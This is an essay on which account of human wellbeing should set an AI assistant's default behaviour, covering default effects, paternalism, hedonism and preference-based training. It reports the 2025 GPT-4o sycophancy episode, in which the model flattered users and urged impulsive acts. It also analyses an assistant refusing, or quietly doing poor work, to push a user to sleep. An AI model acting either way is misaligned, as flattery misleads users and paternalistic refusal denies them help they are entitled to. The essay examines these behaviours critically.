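# Which account of human wellbeing should be built into an AI assistant's defaults

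## Defaults, wellbeing and the choice to be made

People bring work, illnesses, quarrels and plans to general-purpose AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, so the replies often bear on how they live as well as on the task. An assistant that takes any care for its users acts on some idea of what is good for them, whether or not its makers have written one down. Since Plato, philosophers have argued about what makes a life go well, and the companies that build assistants now have to choose an answer or end up with one by accident.

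One request will serve as an example throughout. At 2 a.m. a startup founder asks an assistant to finish the slide deck for an investor meeting, and mentions in passing that 80-hour weeks have become normal. The founder hasn't said whether advice about sleep would be welcome. The assistant could just finish the deck, finish it and add a line about rest, or suggest stopping for the night. Which it does depends largely on decisions made earlier by people at the company that developed it.

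### What a default is and how strongly it pulls

A default is what an assistant does when neither the user nor the operator has said otherwise. An operator is a business or developer that deploys an assistant in its own product and can adjust the assistant's defaults. A firm selling presentation software might tell the assistant to stick to slides. Most people who ask for help with a presentation give no instructions about their own wellbeing, so the default applies.

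Psychologists and economists have studied defaults mainly on forms and sign-up pages, where one option is already ticked. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out version of a choice, where the option applies unless the person declines it, with an opt-in version, where it applies only if the person asks for it. The opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Where people either took the option or left it, uptake rose by about 27 percentage points on average.

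*The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) cites a well-known study of new employees and a retirement plan, in which 86% joined when the employer had preselected the plan and 50% joined when it had not. So roughly half would have joined anyway, 14% turned the plan down even when it was automatic, and the default determined the choice for a little over a third. These figures do not support the common, stronger claim that most people never change a default.

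The effect also varies widely between settings. Of the 58 results that Jachimowicz and colleagues collected, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect and two went the other way. Their check for unpublished studies suggested that, if anything, larger effects were missing. But researchers still disagree about "nudges", the wider group of gentle steers that includes defaults. PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* covers one attempt to correct that literature for unpublished results. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to any single average, because hundreds of studies with different methods and populations cannot all share one effect size. That objection also applies to the 27-point average, which is good evidence that defaults have a strong effect in many settings but a poor guide to their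 effect in any particular one.

Some of the conditions that strengthen the effect of defaults are likely to be present with an assistant. In the pooled studies, defaults worked better when people took them as advice from whoever had designed the choice, and an assistant's remark about sleep is plainly advice. In the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, defaults had a stronger effect when people decided quickly, and little or no effect when they took longer. A founder rushing to finish slides at 2 a.m. is unlikely to look through the settings.

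Nobody in those studies was talking to an AI system. The nearest evidence comes from the menu ChatGPT users once had for choosing a model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on daily use of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Use rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) explains that the lower figures date from before GPT-5's release. Willison takes them as a sign that few people had used the menu to switch from the standard model. OpenAI changed the models on offer at the same time, so this is not a clean test. The menu was at least visible, whereas the founder may not know that the assistant has a policy on overwork, let alone that anyone can change it.

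Scale also matters, because an assistant's default applies in every conversation where nobody overrides it. A human adviser with odd ideas about the good life affects a few dozen clients, who can compare notes with friends who have other advisers. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its products reached more than one billion people a week. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users by December. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that users were already sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. If one message in a million came from somebody in the founder's position, the default would shape 2,500 replies to such people every day.

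A single set of written rules guides all those replies, which OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* describes as essentially an internal instruction manual. More than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, so a rule about healthy working hours has to serve places with quite different ideas of when a person should stop working.

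Defaults now cover actions as well as words. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December 2026) announces the worldwide release of Dots to Plus subscribers. Dots are personal assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities and "find ways to help before you ask". Somebody has to decide what such an assistant should add to a reply about slides, and also whether it should suggest keeping the founder's Sunday free.

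### Wellbeing, and four accounts of it

In everyday speech "wellbeing" tends to mean health. Philosophers use the word more broadly, for whatever is ultimately good for a person. Health may be part of that, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that it is hardly all that matters to anyone. Something is ultimately, or intrinsically, good for a person if it makes their life better in itself, and instrumentally good if it helps them get something else, as money does.

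Most of what the founder is dealing with tonight is instrumental. The deck is for raising money, and the money is for keeping the company alive. It is harder to say what the company is for. Perhaps building it is an achievement that makes the founder's life better in itself, or a route to wealth or a parent's approval. Sleep looks mostly instrumental too, though being rested is also pleasant. An AI developer that writes "encourage users to sleep" into its assistant's rules has picked a means without naming the end, and the rule will fail users for whom more sleep doesn't serve that end.

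The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example close to the founder's situation. A person has the chance to achieve something significant, but it would involve considerable discomfort over several years. Whether the project is worth it for the person's own wellbeing depends on what wellbeing is.

On the hedonic account, wellbeing is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Someone who held it would want to know how the founder feels, tonight and over the coming months, whether worn out and dreading the meeting or absorbed and rather enjoying it.

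The desire-satisfaction account equates wellbeing with getting what one wants. Many versions count only informed desires, meaning what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter through. The founder clearly wants the deck finished, but it is unclear whether they would still want to work 80 hours a week under those conditions.

On the objective-list account, certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys them. Someone who accepts this account could count the company as a real achievement but would worry about the founder's lapsed friendships, even if the founder did not miss them.

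The capability account judges a person's situation by what they are actually able to do and be, so the relevant fact is whether the founder could stop. A founder who is free to go home at six but prefers not to is in a different position from one whose last month of cash depends on this meeting.

Philosophers usually divide theories of wellbeing into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. The capability account came from debates about development and justice, and some of its supporters offer it more as a standard for judging people's circumstances than as a theory of what is ultimately good. The makers of an assistant could still adopt it. For most users on most days the choice would make little difference, since somebody who is ill, friendless and miserable is badly off on any of these accounts. The accounts differ on how well off people are if they choose to work very long hours,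 live alone and like it, or live in ways their neighbours find strange.

Not everyone thinks a general account is necessary. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes and disputes, doubts that any theory will explain how goods such as personal relationships and success in one's aims compare, because so much depends on context. Scanlon also denies that people have a general duty of benevolence, holding that they have particular duties to help others in specific ways, such as relieving their pain. A company that agreed could do without an account of wellbeing and give its assistant a list of rules, such as one for users in pain and another for users in debt. The Encyclopedia replies that such duties conflict, and that anyone who cannot fulfil all of them has to weigh one benefit against another, which requires a notion of wellbeing. This reply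 seems even stronger for an assistant, because nobody can list in advance the situations that a billion people will bring to it.

### What an assistant may do about it

Suppose the makers have settled on an account of wellbeing, and it implies that the founder ought to be in bed. It does not yet follow that the assistant should do anything. People often confuse the question of what is good for a person with the question of what somebody else may do about it. A user who is furious at an assistant for nagging about sleep may entirely agree that sleep is good.

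Paternalism means interfering with or steering a person for their own good without their agreement. A doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient worry is acting paternalistically. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may exercise power over a person against their will only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. He thought that if a different course would be wiser or make someone happier, others could try reasoning with that person, persuading them or even entreating them, but could not compel them or make them suffer for carrying on. Mill counted the moral pressure of public opinion as compulsion, along with legal penalties.

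Mill's distinction does not exactly match the definition of paternalism, because people can be steered without being compelled, and defaults are a standard way to do this. The idea that institutions can influence behaviour while leaving people free to choose is called "libertarian paternalism", as PsyPost notes. An assistant that quietly planned the founder's week around eight hours of sleep a night would compel nobody but would still be paternalistic. An open remark is easier to defend, since the founder can answer it.

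An assistant's possible responses range from doing the task without addressing the user's wellbeing to declining the task entirely. In the table below, an "unprompted remark" is a comment on the user's wellbeing that the user did not ask for.

| Response | With the founder at 2 a.m. | On Mill's distinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | Finishes the deck and adds nothing | Neither reasoning nor compelling |
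| One unprompted remark | Finishes the deck and mentions the hours, once | Reasoning |
| Pressing | Finishes the deck but keeps returning to the subject | Persuading or entreating, until the founder cannot get away from it |
| Withholding help | Does a few slides and leaves the rest for the morning | Disputed |
| Refusing | Will not touch the deck until the founder has slept | Compelling, or close to it |

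A company that stays silent to avoid taking sides is still choosing a default, and research gives some reason to doubt that hands-off defaults are neutral. In an organ-donation study that White describes, 82% of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default and 42% when it was not. Among participants who had to choose with nothing preselected, the figure was 79%. The default that seemed to leave people alone moved them furthest from what they chose when asked directly. It is unknown whether the same holds for remarks about overwork, but a company cannot assume that saying nothing has no effect.

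Withholding help and refusing are harder to classify. A friend who won't proofread slides at 2 a.m. compels nobody, since the founder can do the work alone or find someone else, and by that reasoning neither does an assistant that declines. But the friend has their own sleep to protect, while the assistant's only reason would be the founder's good. Its refusal in effect penalizes the founder for staying up, which is very close to what Mill ruled out. When the assistant refuses everyone in the founder's position, the refusal also starts to resemble the social pressure that Mill ranked alongside the law. A deliberately slow or shoddy deck would be worse than an open refusal, because the founder could not object to something they had no way of noticing.

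Any of the four accounts can be combined with any of these responses. A company could be sure that friendship is good for everyone and still have its assistant keep quiet about it. Another could hold that only the user's own wishes count and still have its assistant challenge the user firmly whenever those wishes seemed ill-informed.

### What a usable account has to supply

An account of wellbeing can be true and still not help the person writing the default. That person first needs a definite target for the assistant to promote or protect. "Leave the user feeling better" names such a target, while "Be good for the user" does not. Even then, it matters a great deal whether the user should feel better by the end of the conversation or by the end of the year.

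Defaults also need a signal that the assistant can observe and that rises and falls with the target. A colleague can see the founder's face and remember how last winter went. The assistant has only the text of the conversation, perhaps some record of earlier ones, and sometimes the local time. The 80 hours are in the conversation only because the founder mentioned them. A default meant to depend on how rested users are will in practice depend on how they talk about being tired, and some people joke about it constantly while others never mention it.

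Finally, the account has to settle disputed cases. If the founder replies that everything is fine and that this is the best year of their life, the assistant must either drop the subject or pursue it. An instruction to balance care against autonomy does not determine which. The assistant's response then depends on whatever habits the model picked up in training, which amount to a default that nobody chose.

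An account may do well on one of these requirements and badly on another. For instance, the assistant can easily identify the founder's immediate wish from the request, but that wish gives it almost no guidance on whether 80-hour weeks are a good idea.

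## The hedonic account: serving how people feel

On the hedonic account, the founder's money, company and sleep matter only for how they make the founder feel. Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, turned this old idea into a procedure. He valued a pleasure or pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness. To judge an act, one also counts the pleasures and pains likely to follow from the first ones, then subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure.

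Critics called this a philosophy for swine because it puts all pleasures on a par. Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, so reading Shakespeare is worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. The usual objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that Mill then counts something besides pleasantness as valuable. Later in the nineteenth century Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, treated pleasure more plainly, as a feeling that moves people to prolong it or bring it about. Bramble (2016) names Fred Feldman, Roger Crisp, Chris Heathwood and Ben Bradley as recent defenders of hedonism.

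In Crisp's version of the swine objection, a soul can choose either the composer Haydn's 77 years or an oyster's life of faint pleasure, which can last as long as the soul likes. If pleasure is added up as Bentham proposed, a long enough oyster life is better. Crisp replies that Haydn's life contains more enjoyment however long the oyster lives. In *Reasons and the Good*, a review of Crisp's book of the same name, Heathwood finds this close to inconceivable, because it would imply that the best meal anyone ever ate was less enjoyable than hearing somebody quote Mark Twain. The example has practical relevance for an AI assistant, which can supply mild amusement for as many hours as anyone will take.

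### Pleasure as sensation and as attitude

Hedonists also disagree about what pleasure is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* lists Crisp and Bradley among those who treat it as something felt. But basking in the sun and solving a crossword clue don't seem to share any one feeling. Crisp compares enjoyable feelings to colours, which look nothing like one another but are all colours. Heathwood answers that the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard is horrible to some people and leaves others unmoved. If the unpleasantness belonged to the sensation itself, one of those groups would be wrong about it.

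On the alternative view, a sensation is pleasant because of the attitude a person takes towards it. For Feldman, a sensory pleasure is a sensation that one is pleased to be having. People can also be pleased that something is the case without feeling anything. Heathwood analyses being pleased as wanting something and believing that one has it, which brings hedonism close to the desire-satisfaction account.

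The founder at 2 a.m. may have a headache and sore eyes and still be glad to be building a company. The night is bad if we measure sensation but may be good if we measure attitude. "Improve the user's mood" doesn't specify which to measure, so whoever designs the measurement will end up deciding.

### Adding up moments

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, gave Bentham's procedure a modern form. They start from "instant utility", meaning how good or bad a single moment feels, and add it up over time:

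*W* = ∫ *u*(*t*) d*t*, from the start of the period to its end, *T*

Here *u*(*t*) is the feeling at time *t*, positive if pleasant, negative if unpleasant and zero if neutral. Every moment has the same weight no matter when it comes, so Bentham's criterion of nearness is not counted. An hour at −3 lowers the total by three point-hours.

Suppose the founder asks whether the deck is ready, but its revenue forecast contains an error. The assistant could praise the deck or point out the error. The invented figures below show changes from the founder's usual mood, on a scale from −10 to 10, and assume that the corrected forecast makes the following month go slightly better.

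| | Praise | Pointing out the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First two hours | +2 × 2 = +4 | −3 × 2 = −6 |
| Next 480 waking hours (30 days) | 0 | +0.2 × 480 = +96 |
| Total after two hours | +4 | −6 |
| Total after a month | +4 | +90 |

The candid reply overtakes the praise after 50 more waking hours, a little over three days. Even if the better month were not certain, the candid reply would still come out ahead as long as the chance of that month was above roughly one in ten.

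Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, questions the formula's assumptions that one can value each moment separately from its neighbours and that timing makes no difference. Many people think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and gets worse, even when the totals match. *Back to Kahneman* also questions whether life divides neatly into episodes that can be measured and added. These worries seem more serious for judging a whole life than for comparing two replies to one question. Kahneman and colleagues claim less than Bentham did, since they offer the formula for cases where somebody has already decided, on other grounds, that feeling is what counts.

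### What an assistant can detect

No assistant can read *u*(*t*) directly. The most readily available evidence is the tone of the user's messages. Researchers in affective computing, the field that builds systems to recognise and respond to emotion, have worked on this problem for two decades. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy on recognition tasks but several weaknesses beyond them: systems perform worse on text unlike their training text, people mask their feelings, deliberately or not, and systems that detect sadness often cannot infer its cause, so they offer little guidance on how to respond. A curt message at 2 a.m. could come from someone who is miserable or just in a hurry. Heart rate and skin conductance are harder to control than tone, but the founder would have to wear a sensor and agree to share the readings.

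Asking is better in some ways, because the founder knows things about the night that no classifier can infer. But people often say "fine, thanks" just to be polite. Philosophers also disagree about whether people always notice how they feel. Daniel Haybron describes living with a refrigerator that whines so often that one stops hearing it, until it falls silent and one feels great relief. Haybron and Bramble think the noise was unpleasant all along. Feldman denies that anyone can have an experience without being aware of it. If Haybron and Bramble are right, a founder months into 80-hour weeks could honestly report feeling fine and be mistaken.

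Mood sampling comes closest to the formula. The user agrees to answer a short question at various times of day, so the answers also cover hours spent away from the assistant. Yin and colleagues want researchers to collect such reports over long periods, along with people's goals and actions, so that systems can learn what causes lasting changes. But the questions repeatedly interrupt users, and the people who are worst off may be the least likely to answer.

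The easiest signal to collect is a rating at the end, such as a thumbs-up. It measures how people remember feeling, which can differ a good deal from how they felt at the time. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested this on 32 male students. In one trial, each student held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another, he held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters warmed the water to about 15 °C, which still hurt but usually less. The order of the trials varied, and the students adjusted a dial throughout to show their discomfort. They then chose which trial to repeat.

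The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus half a minute more, and 22 of the 32 chose it. When the experimenters repeated the study without the dial, 24 of 37 did the same. Most students could tell which trial had lasted longer but gave this little weight. One muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the peak-end rule, under which people judge an episode roughly by the average of its worst (or best) moment and its last. On the 14-point dial, discomfort was about 8.4 after a minute in both trials and fell by about 2.7 in the extra half-minute. Taking the one-minute reading as the peak, the short trial averages 8.4 and the long one about 7, so people remember the long trial as less bad even though it involves more discomfort in total. The rule also held in a hospital trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, described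 by Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin. Doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of the patients, chosen at random, and those patients remembered the procedure as less bad.

An assistant trained on end-of-chat ratings could learn the same trick. Three frustrating hours on the deck followed by a warm last message might score better than one frustrating hour with a plain ending. Asking users how satisfied they are with their lives wouldn't solve this, because that also asks for a judgement rather than measuring how they feel.

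### The default it implies, and the time horizon

If the assistant counts feelings over a month or more, the default is reasonably clear. It comforts people who are upset, leaves out distressing details they cannot use, and gives unwelcome news when the later gain is likely to exceed the hurt. It would finish the founder's deck and point out the error in the forecast. If a rival had raised money that day and the founder could do nothing about it before morning, the assistant might not mention it until after the meeting, because on this account honesty matters only for its effect on people's feelings.

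The same arithmetic applies to a remark about sleep. Suppose the remark irritates the founder, lowering their mood by one point for ten minutes, and an earlier night would raise it by one point for ten hours the next day. A single remark then improves mood on balance if more than one founder in sixty acts on it. Repeating it to someone who has just ignored it causes as much irritation and is less likely to work.

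Shortening the horizon changes the default. In the worked example, praise scores higher if the count stops within three days. A company that trains its model on ratings given seconds after a reply has in effect set *T* to a few minutes, regardless of its written rules on users' long-term good. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it flattered users.

Compulsive use has the same structure. Suppose each visit to the assistant lifts the user's mood by one point for half an hour, but the lost time lowers it by 0.1 points for the other 15 waking hours. The visit adds 0.5 point-hours and takes away 1.5. A team that measures mood only during conversations sees the gain and will count ten visits as ten successes. Measuring for longer is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to apply because a month of somebody's mood depends far more on investors, family and health than on one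 reply. The team would have to compare large groups of users given different defaults.

### The experience machine

Considering users' feelings over the long term rules out flattery they eventually see through, but not flattery they never detect. The philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, the experience machine, addresses such cases. The machine gives people any experience they want, such as writing a great poem or being loved, without their knowing that it isn't real. In the 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, people plug in for life. If only feelings matter, plugging in is the best thing an ordinary person could do for themselves. Nozick expected people to refuse, and took this as a sign that they also want to do things and be a certain sort of person.

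In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality to the machine. About a third of those 66 gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as the risk that the machine might break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, which is a moral reason rather than one about their own good.

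De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that the refusals may come from status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things as they are, and from risk aversion. In an earlier experiment, De Brigard told students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. In the most quoted result, only 13% (three of 24 students) chose reality, but De Brigard had told this group that life outside would be worse. Among students told only that life outside was unlike the one they knew, 59% stayed. Leaving also meant losing everyone they knew, so attachment to people may account for part of the result.

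Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half of life in the machine, and 55% of participants thought the stranger should choose the machine. Weijers concludes that a fairer version of the story gives no strong evidence for or against theories that say only mental states matter. That seems right. The experiments undermine an argument that many textbooks present as decisive, but they don't show that hedonism is true, since 45% still chose reality for someone who had little to lose by staying.

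Later versions drop the choice about plugging in. Crisp and the philosopher Eden Lin compare two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, only one of which is real. Shelly Kagan's example is a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family and colleagues loved him, when they were all deceiving him for gain. Most people think the real or undeceived life is better. In one survey, over 90% chose the real life for a stranger, although they could not answer that the two were equal. Hedonists reply that, since the lives feel the same, someone who prefers the real one gives up no pleasure, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism will prefer it.

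That reply gives a company a good reason to be honest. A founder whose assistant praised every pitch deck, and who never found out that the praise was empty, would be like Kagan's deceived businessman on a smaller scale. If honesty and flattery would leave users feeling equally good over the long run, a company that isn't certain hedonism is true loses nothing by choosing honesty. In the hard cases, the lie would leave users feeling better permanently, and the hedonic account favours the lie.

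### Whether aiming at pleasure defeats itself

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strongest hedonist reply accepts that people care about reality and explains why caring about it is good for them. People who value friendship or achievement for its own sake get more pleasure from it than those who pursue it for the pleasure. The reply draws on what Sidgwick called the fundamental paradox of hedonism, that people who are too intent on pleasure end up with less of it. In Sidgwick's example, people about to play a game want the excitement of the contest and don't much care about winning, but to get that excitement they have to start wanting to win. A player who keeps checking whether the game is fun never quite gets into it.

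Sidgwick did not think this made hedonism futile. People often forget their ultimate aims while busy with the means, so a sensible hedonist can become absorbed in a project and only occasionally ask whether it is worth the trouble. He called the principle "self-limiting".

The paradox concerns people who pursue their own pleasure. An assistant would be pursuing someone else's, so it can aim at the founder's enjoyment while the founder thinks only about slides. But if it makes that aim obvious, for example by asking every twenty minutes how the founder is feeling, it breaks the absorption that made the work enjoyable. Hiding the aim doesn't solve the problem, because secretly steering people towards good moods is paternalistic. It would be better for the assistant to help with whatever the user is trying to do, and for its makers to check from time to time, openly and with users' consent,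 whether people feel better for it.

Sidgwick thought the paradox of hedonism, that pursuing pleasure directly makes it harder to get, was strong for active enjoyments such as work, study and art, but barely noticeable for passive ones. A system that optimises for pleasure will therefore do best with passive enjoyments and tend to drift towards entertaining people. It can also take over activities they would have enjoyed. Sidgwick noted that the pleasures of pursuit often matter more than those of attainment, and an assistant that produces a finished pitch deck in a minute removes the pursuit. A founder who needs the deck at 2 a.m. will probably be grateful, but someone writing a first novel might not want it written for them.

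## The desire-satisfaction account: serving what people want

Someone writing a first novel usually wants to write it themselves. On the desire-satisfaction account, that is reason enough for an assistant to leave the writing to them, even if being handed a finished book would please them more. The account also explains what is wrong with empty praise. A desire is satisfied only if the world turns out as the person wanted, so calling a founder's bad pitch deck good doesn't satisfy their desire for a good one.

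Much of the account's support comes from the idea that nothing can be good for people if it would never appeal to them. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, takes this idea from the philosopher Peter Railton. Plant, in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, gives the example of a painter who is miserable from poverty and rejection but firmly believes that life as an accountant would be worse. A hedonist has to recommend accountancy if it would make the painter happier, while a desire theorist can side with the painter.

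### From present desires to an ideal adviser

The simplest version counts whatever people now want for its own sake. Heathwood imagines a skier who wants snow in the mountains but has to cancel the trip. The snow falls anyway but doesn't benefit the skier, who wanted it only for skiing. What people ask an assistant for is usually also a means to something else. A founder wants a pitch deck to raise money, and if the investors cancel the meeting, the finished deck is worth very little. So even under this version, the assistant has to consider the aim behind a request.

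To judge a whole life, a "summative" theory adds up the desires in it:

*W* = Σ *s*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the strength of desire *i*, and *f*ᵢ is +1 if the person gets what they wanted and −1 if they don't. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case that poses a problem for this sum. Somebody offers to addict you to a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for it, and you will always have a supply. The strengths below are invented.

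| Each day | Without the drug | With the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary desires satisfied | +20 | +20 |
| Ordinary desires frustrated | −8 | −8 |
| Desire to be free of addiction | +3 | −3 |
| Morning craving | none | +9 |
| Total | +15 | +18 |

The addicted life scores three points a day higher, yet Parfit expected few people to accept the offer. He preferred a version that counts only "global" desires, meaning desires about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. This version excludes the cravings and ranks the life without the drug higher because the person wants to lead that life. An assistant can create the same problem by getting its users into the habit of a morning check-in. If it then provides one every day, a team that counts satisfied requests will record a daily success.

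Some people never form whole-life desires, and Heathwood notes that philosophers have questioned whether such desires should always override other desires. For example, a founder who has wanted to build a company since university, but tonight wants only to go to bed, may be right to go to bed.

Other versions correct for ignorance. In Heathwood's example, a person longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. The informed-desire version doesn't count that longing if it would vanish once the person knew about the allergy. Richard Brandt's test was whether a desire would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. But James Griffin pointed out that a fully informed version of himself might love caviar. The actual Griffin had never acquired the taste, so "you would do me no favour by giving me caviar now". Similarly, a founder might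 want a forty-page financial model if they had ten years' training in finance, but the actual founder couldn't use it.

Railton answered by asking what the informed self would want for the actual self. An informed Griffin might want to keep the caviar from the uninformed one. But the informed self might also despise the actual self's ignorance and wish it harm, so this version must also require the informed self to be kind.

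The versions call for different evidence:

| Version | Evidence an assistant could use | In the founder's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present desires | Requests, choices and ratings | "Finish the deck" |
| Whole-life desires | Stated plans, answers to questions about life overall | What the founder has said the company is for |
| Informed desires | What people choose once they have the facts | Whether the founder still wants to send the deck after hearing about the error |
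| Ideal adviser | Only a prediction | What a wiser founder would advise at 2 a.m. |

### Life satisfaction

Social scientists often measure wellbeing by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some philosophers go further and hold that wellbeing consists in such a judgement. Plant argues that this view is the same as the whole-life desire theory. Both assume that people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well, and Plant asks how anyone could judge their life overall except by comparing how it is going with how they want it to go.

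Daniel Haybron distinguished life-satisfaction theories from desire theories on the grounds that satisfaction with life is a state of mind, whereas a desire can come true without the person knowing. Plant replies that either theory can make wellbeing depend only on a person's state of mind or also on facts outside it. For example, L. W. Sumner defends a life-satisfaction theory but denies that people are doing well if they are content only because they don't know that their partner is unfaithful. Heathwood has defended a desire theory on which what matters is whether people believe they are getting what they want.

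Plant's argument seems stronger for the theories than for the survey question. Haybron also observed that people may call a life satisfactory because it is good enough, even when they think it is going badly. Plant answers that the theory doesn't need the word "satisfied", but the survey question uses it, so a founder's score of eight might reflect only modest hopes.

Plant rejects the whole-life theory because, if a person's life goes as well as they judge it to be going, they can make it go perfectly by deciding that it does. A company that targeted life satisfaction could raise users' scores by having the assistant persuade them to rate their lives more highly, which would cost the company much less than helping them.

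### Why this account is closest to current practice

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will choose. Training then makes the assistant more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the usual assumption about how choices relate to scores. For two replies it amounts to:

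P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

*U* is how valuable a reply is to the person choosing, and *β* is how reliably people choose the more valuable reply. With *β* set to 1, a reply that 75% of people choose scores about 1.1 points higher than the other reply. The difference is the same whether they chose it for its accuracy or its flattery, because the formula doesn't include their reasons.

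Economists made a similar move in the twentieth century. As Heathwood recounts, A. C. Pigou thought welfare consisted of states of mind and used people's desires, expressed in money, to measure it indirectly. Later economists dropped the states of mind and treated satisfied preferences as welfare itself.

AI researchers often substitute preferences for values without saying so. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences. They drew their sample from papers citing four influential works, most of them about training on human feedback, which probably tilted it towards preferences. Still, those four works shaped how companies train assistants.

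A rating does not always express a desire, though. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers usually ask hired raters a narrower question, such as how well a reply follows the instructions. A rater can answer that without wanting the reply. A thumbs-up from someone using the assistant for their own purposes is closer to a record of what they want.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company already trained its models on several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update combined the new signal with other changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial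 when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Before the release, the model generally did well on automated tests. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it went with the users and launched the model.

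The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

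The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, much the same evidence that had helped make the model sycophantic. OpenAI's written rules, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

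OpenAI then promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when metrics looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and announce even subtle updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That is a step from momentary desires towards desires about longer stretches of life. The same statement promised users more control, because no single default could suit 500 million weekly users.

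The episode shows that many people can approve of an assistant's individual replies without approving of the assistant overall. It doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, because OpenAI made several changes at once and the memory feature made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

### The case against preferences, and the replies

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that better ratings would not solve the problem. They use "preferentist" for a cluster of views which hold that people act to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an aligned AI system satisfies the preferences of its user, or of everyone combined. They first object that a preference only ranks one option above another. It leaves out the reasons, and without those nobody can tell how the preference extends to new cases. If the founder picks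 the shorter of two drafts, she may like brevity, or she may just be tired because it is 2 a.m.

People also face options that they cannot rank. In one of the paper's examples, a person must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country where they would be secure but have no political freedom. They might prefer neither option without thinking the two equally good. A single score for each option hides this, and so does the sum *W*.

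Preferences also change. When people learn new facts, their later preferences are arguably better informed. But preferences also change gradually, or when people take up a new way of life or become parents, and then no fact settles whether the earlier or the later preferences were right. Brandt thought this was the account's fundamental difficulty. In Heathwood's example, somebody wants for years to go skydiving on their fortieth birthday, then dreads it as the day approaches. Cancelling looks sensible, unless they will regret it for the rest of their life.

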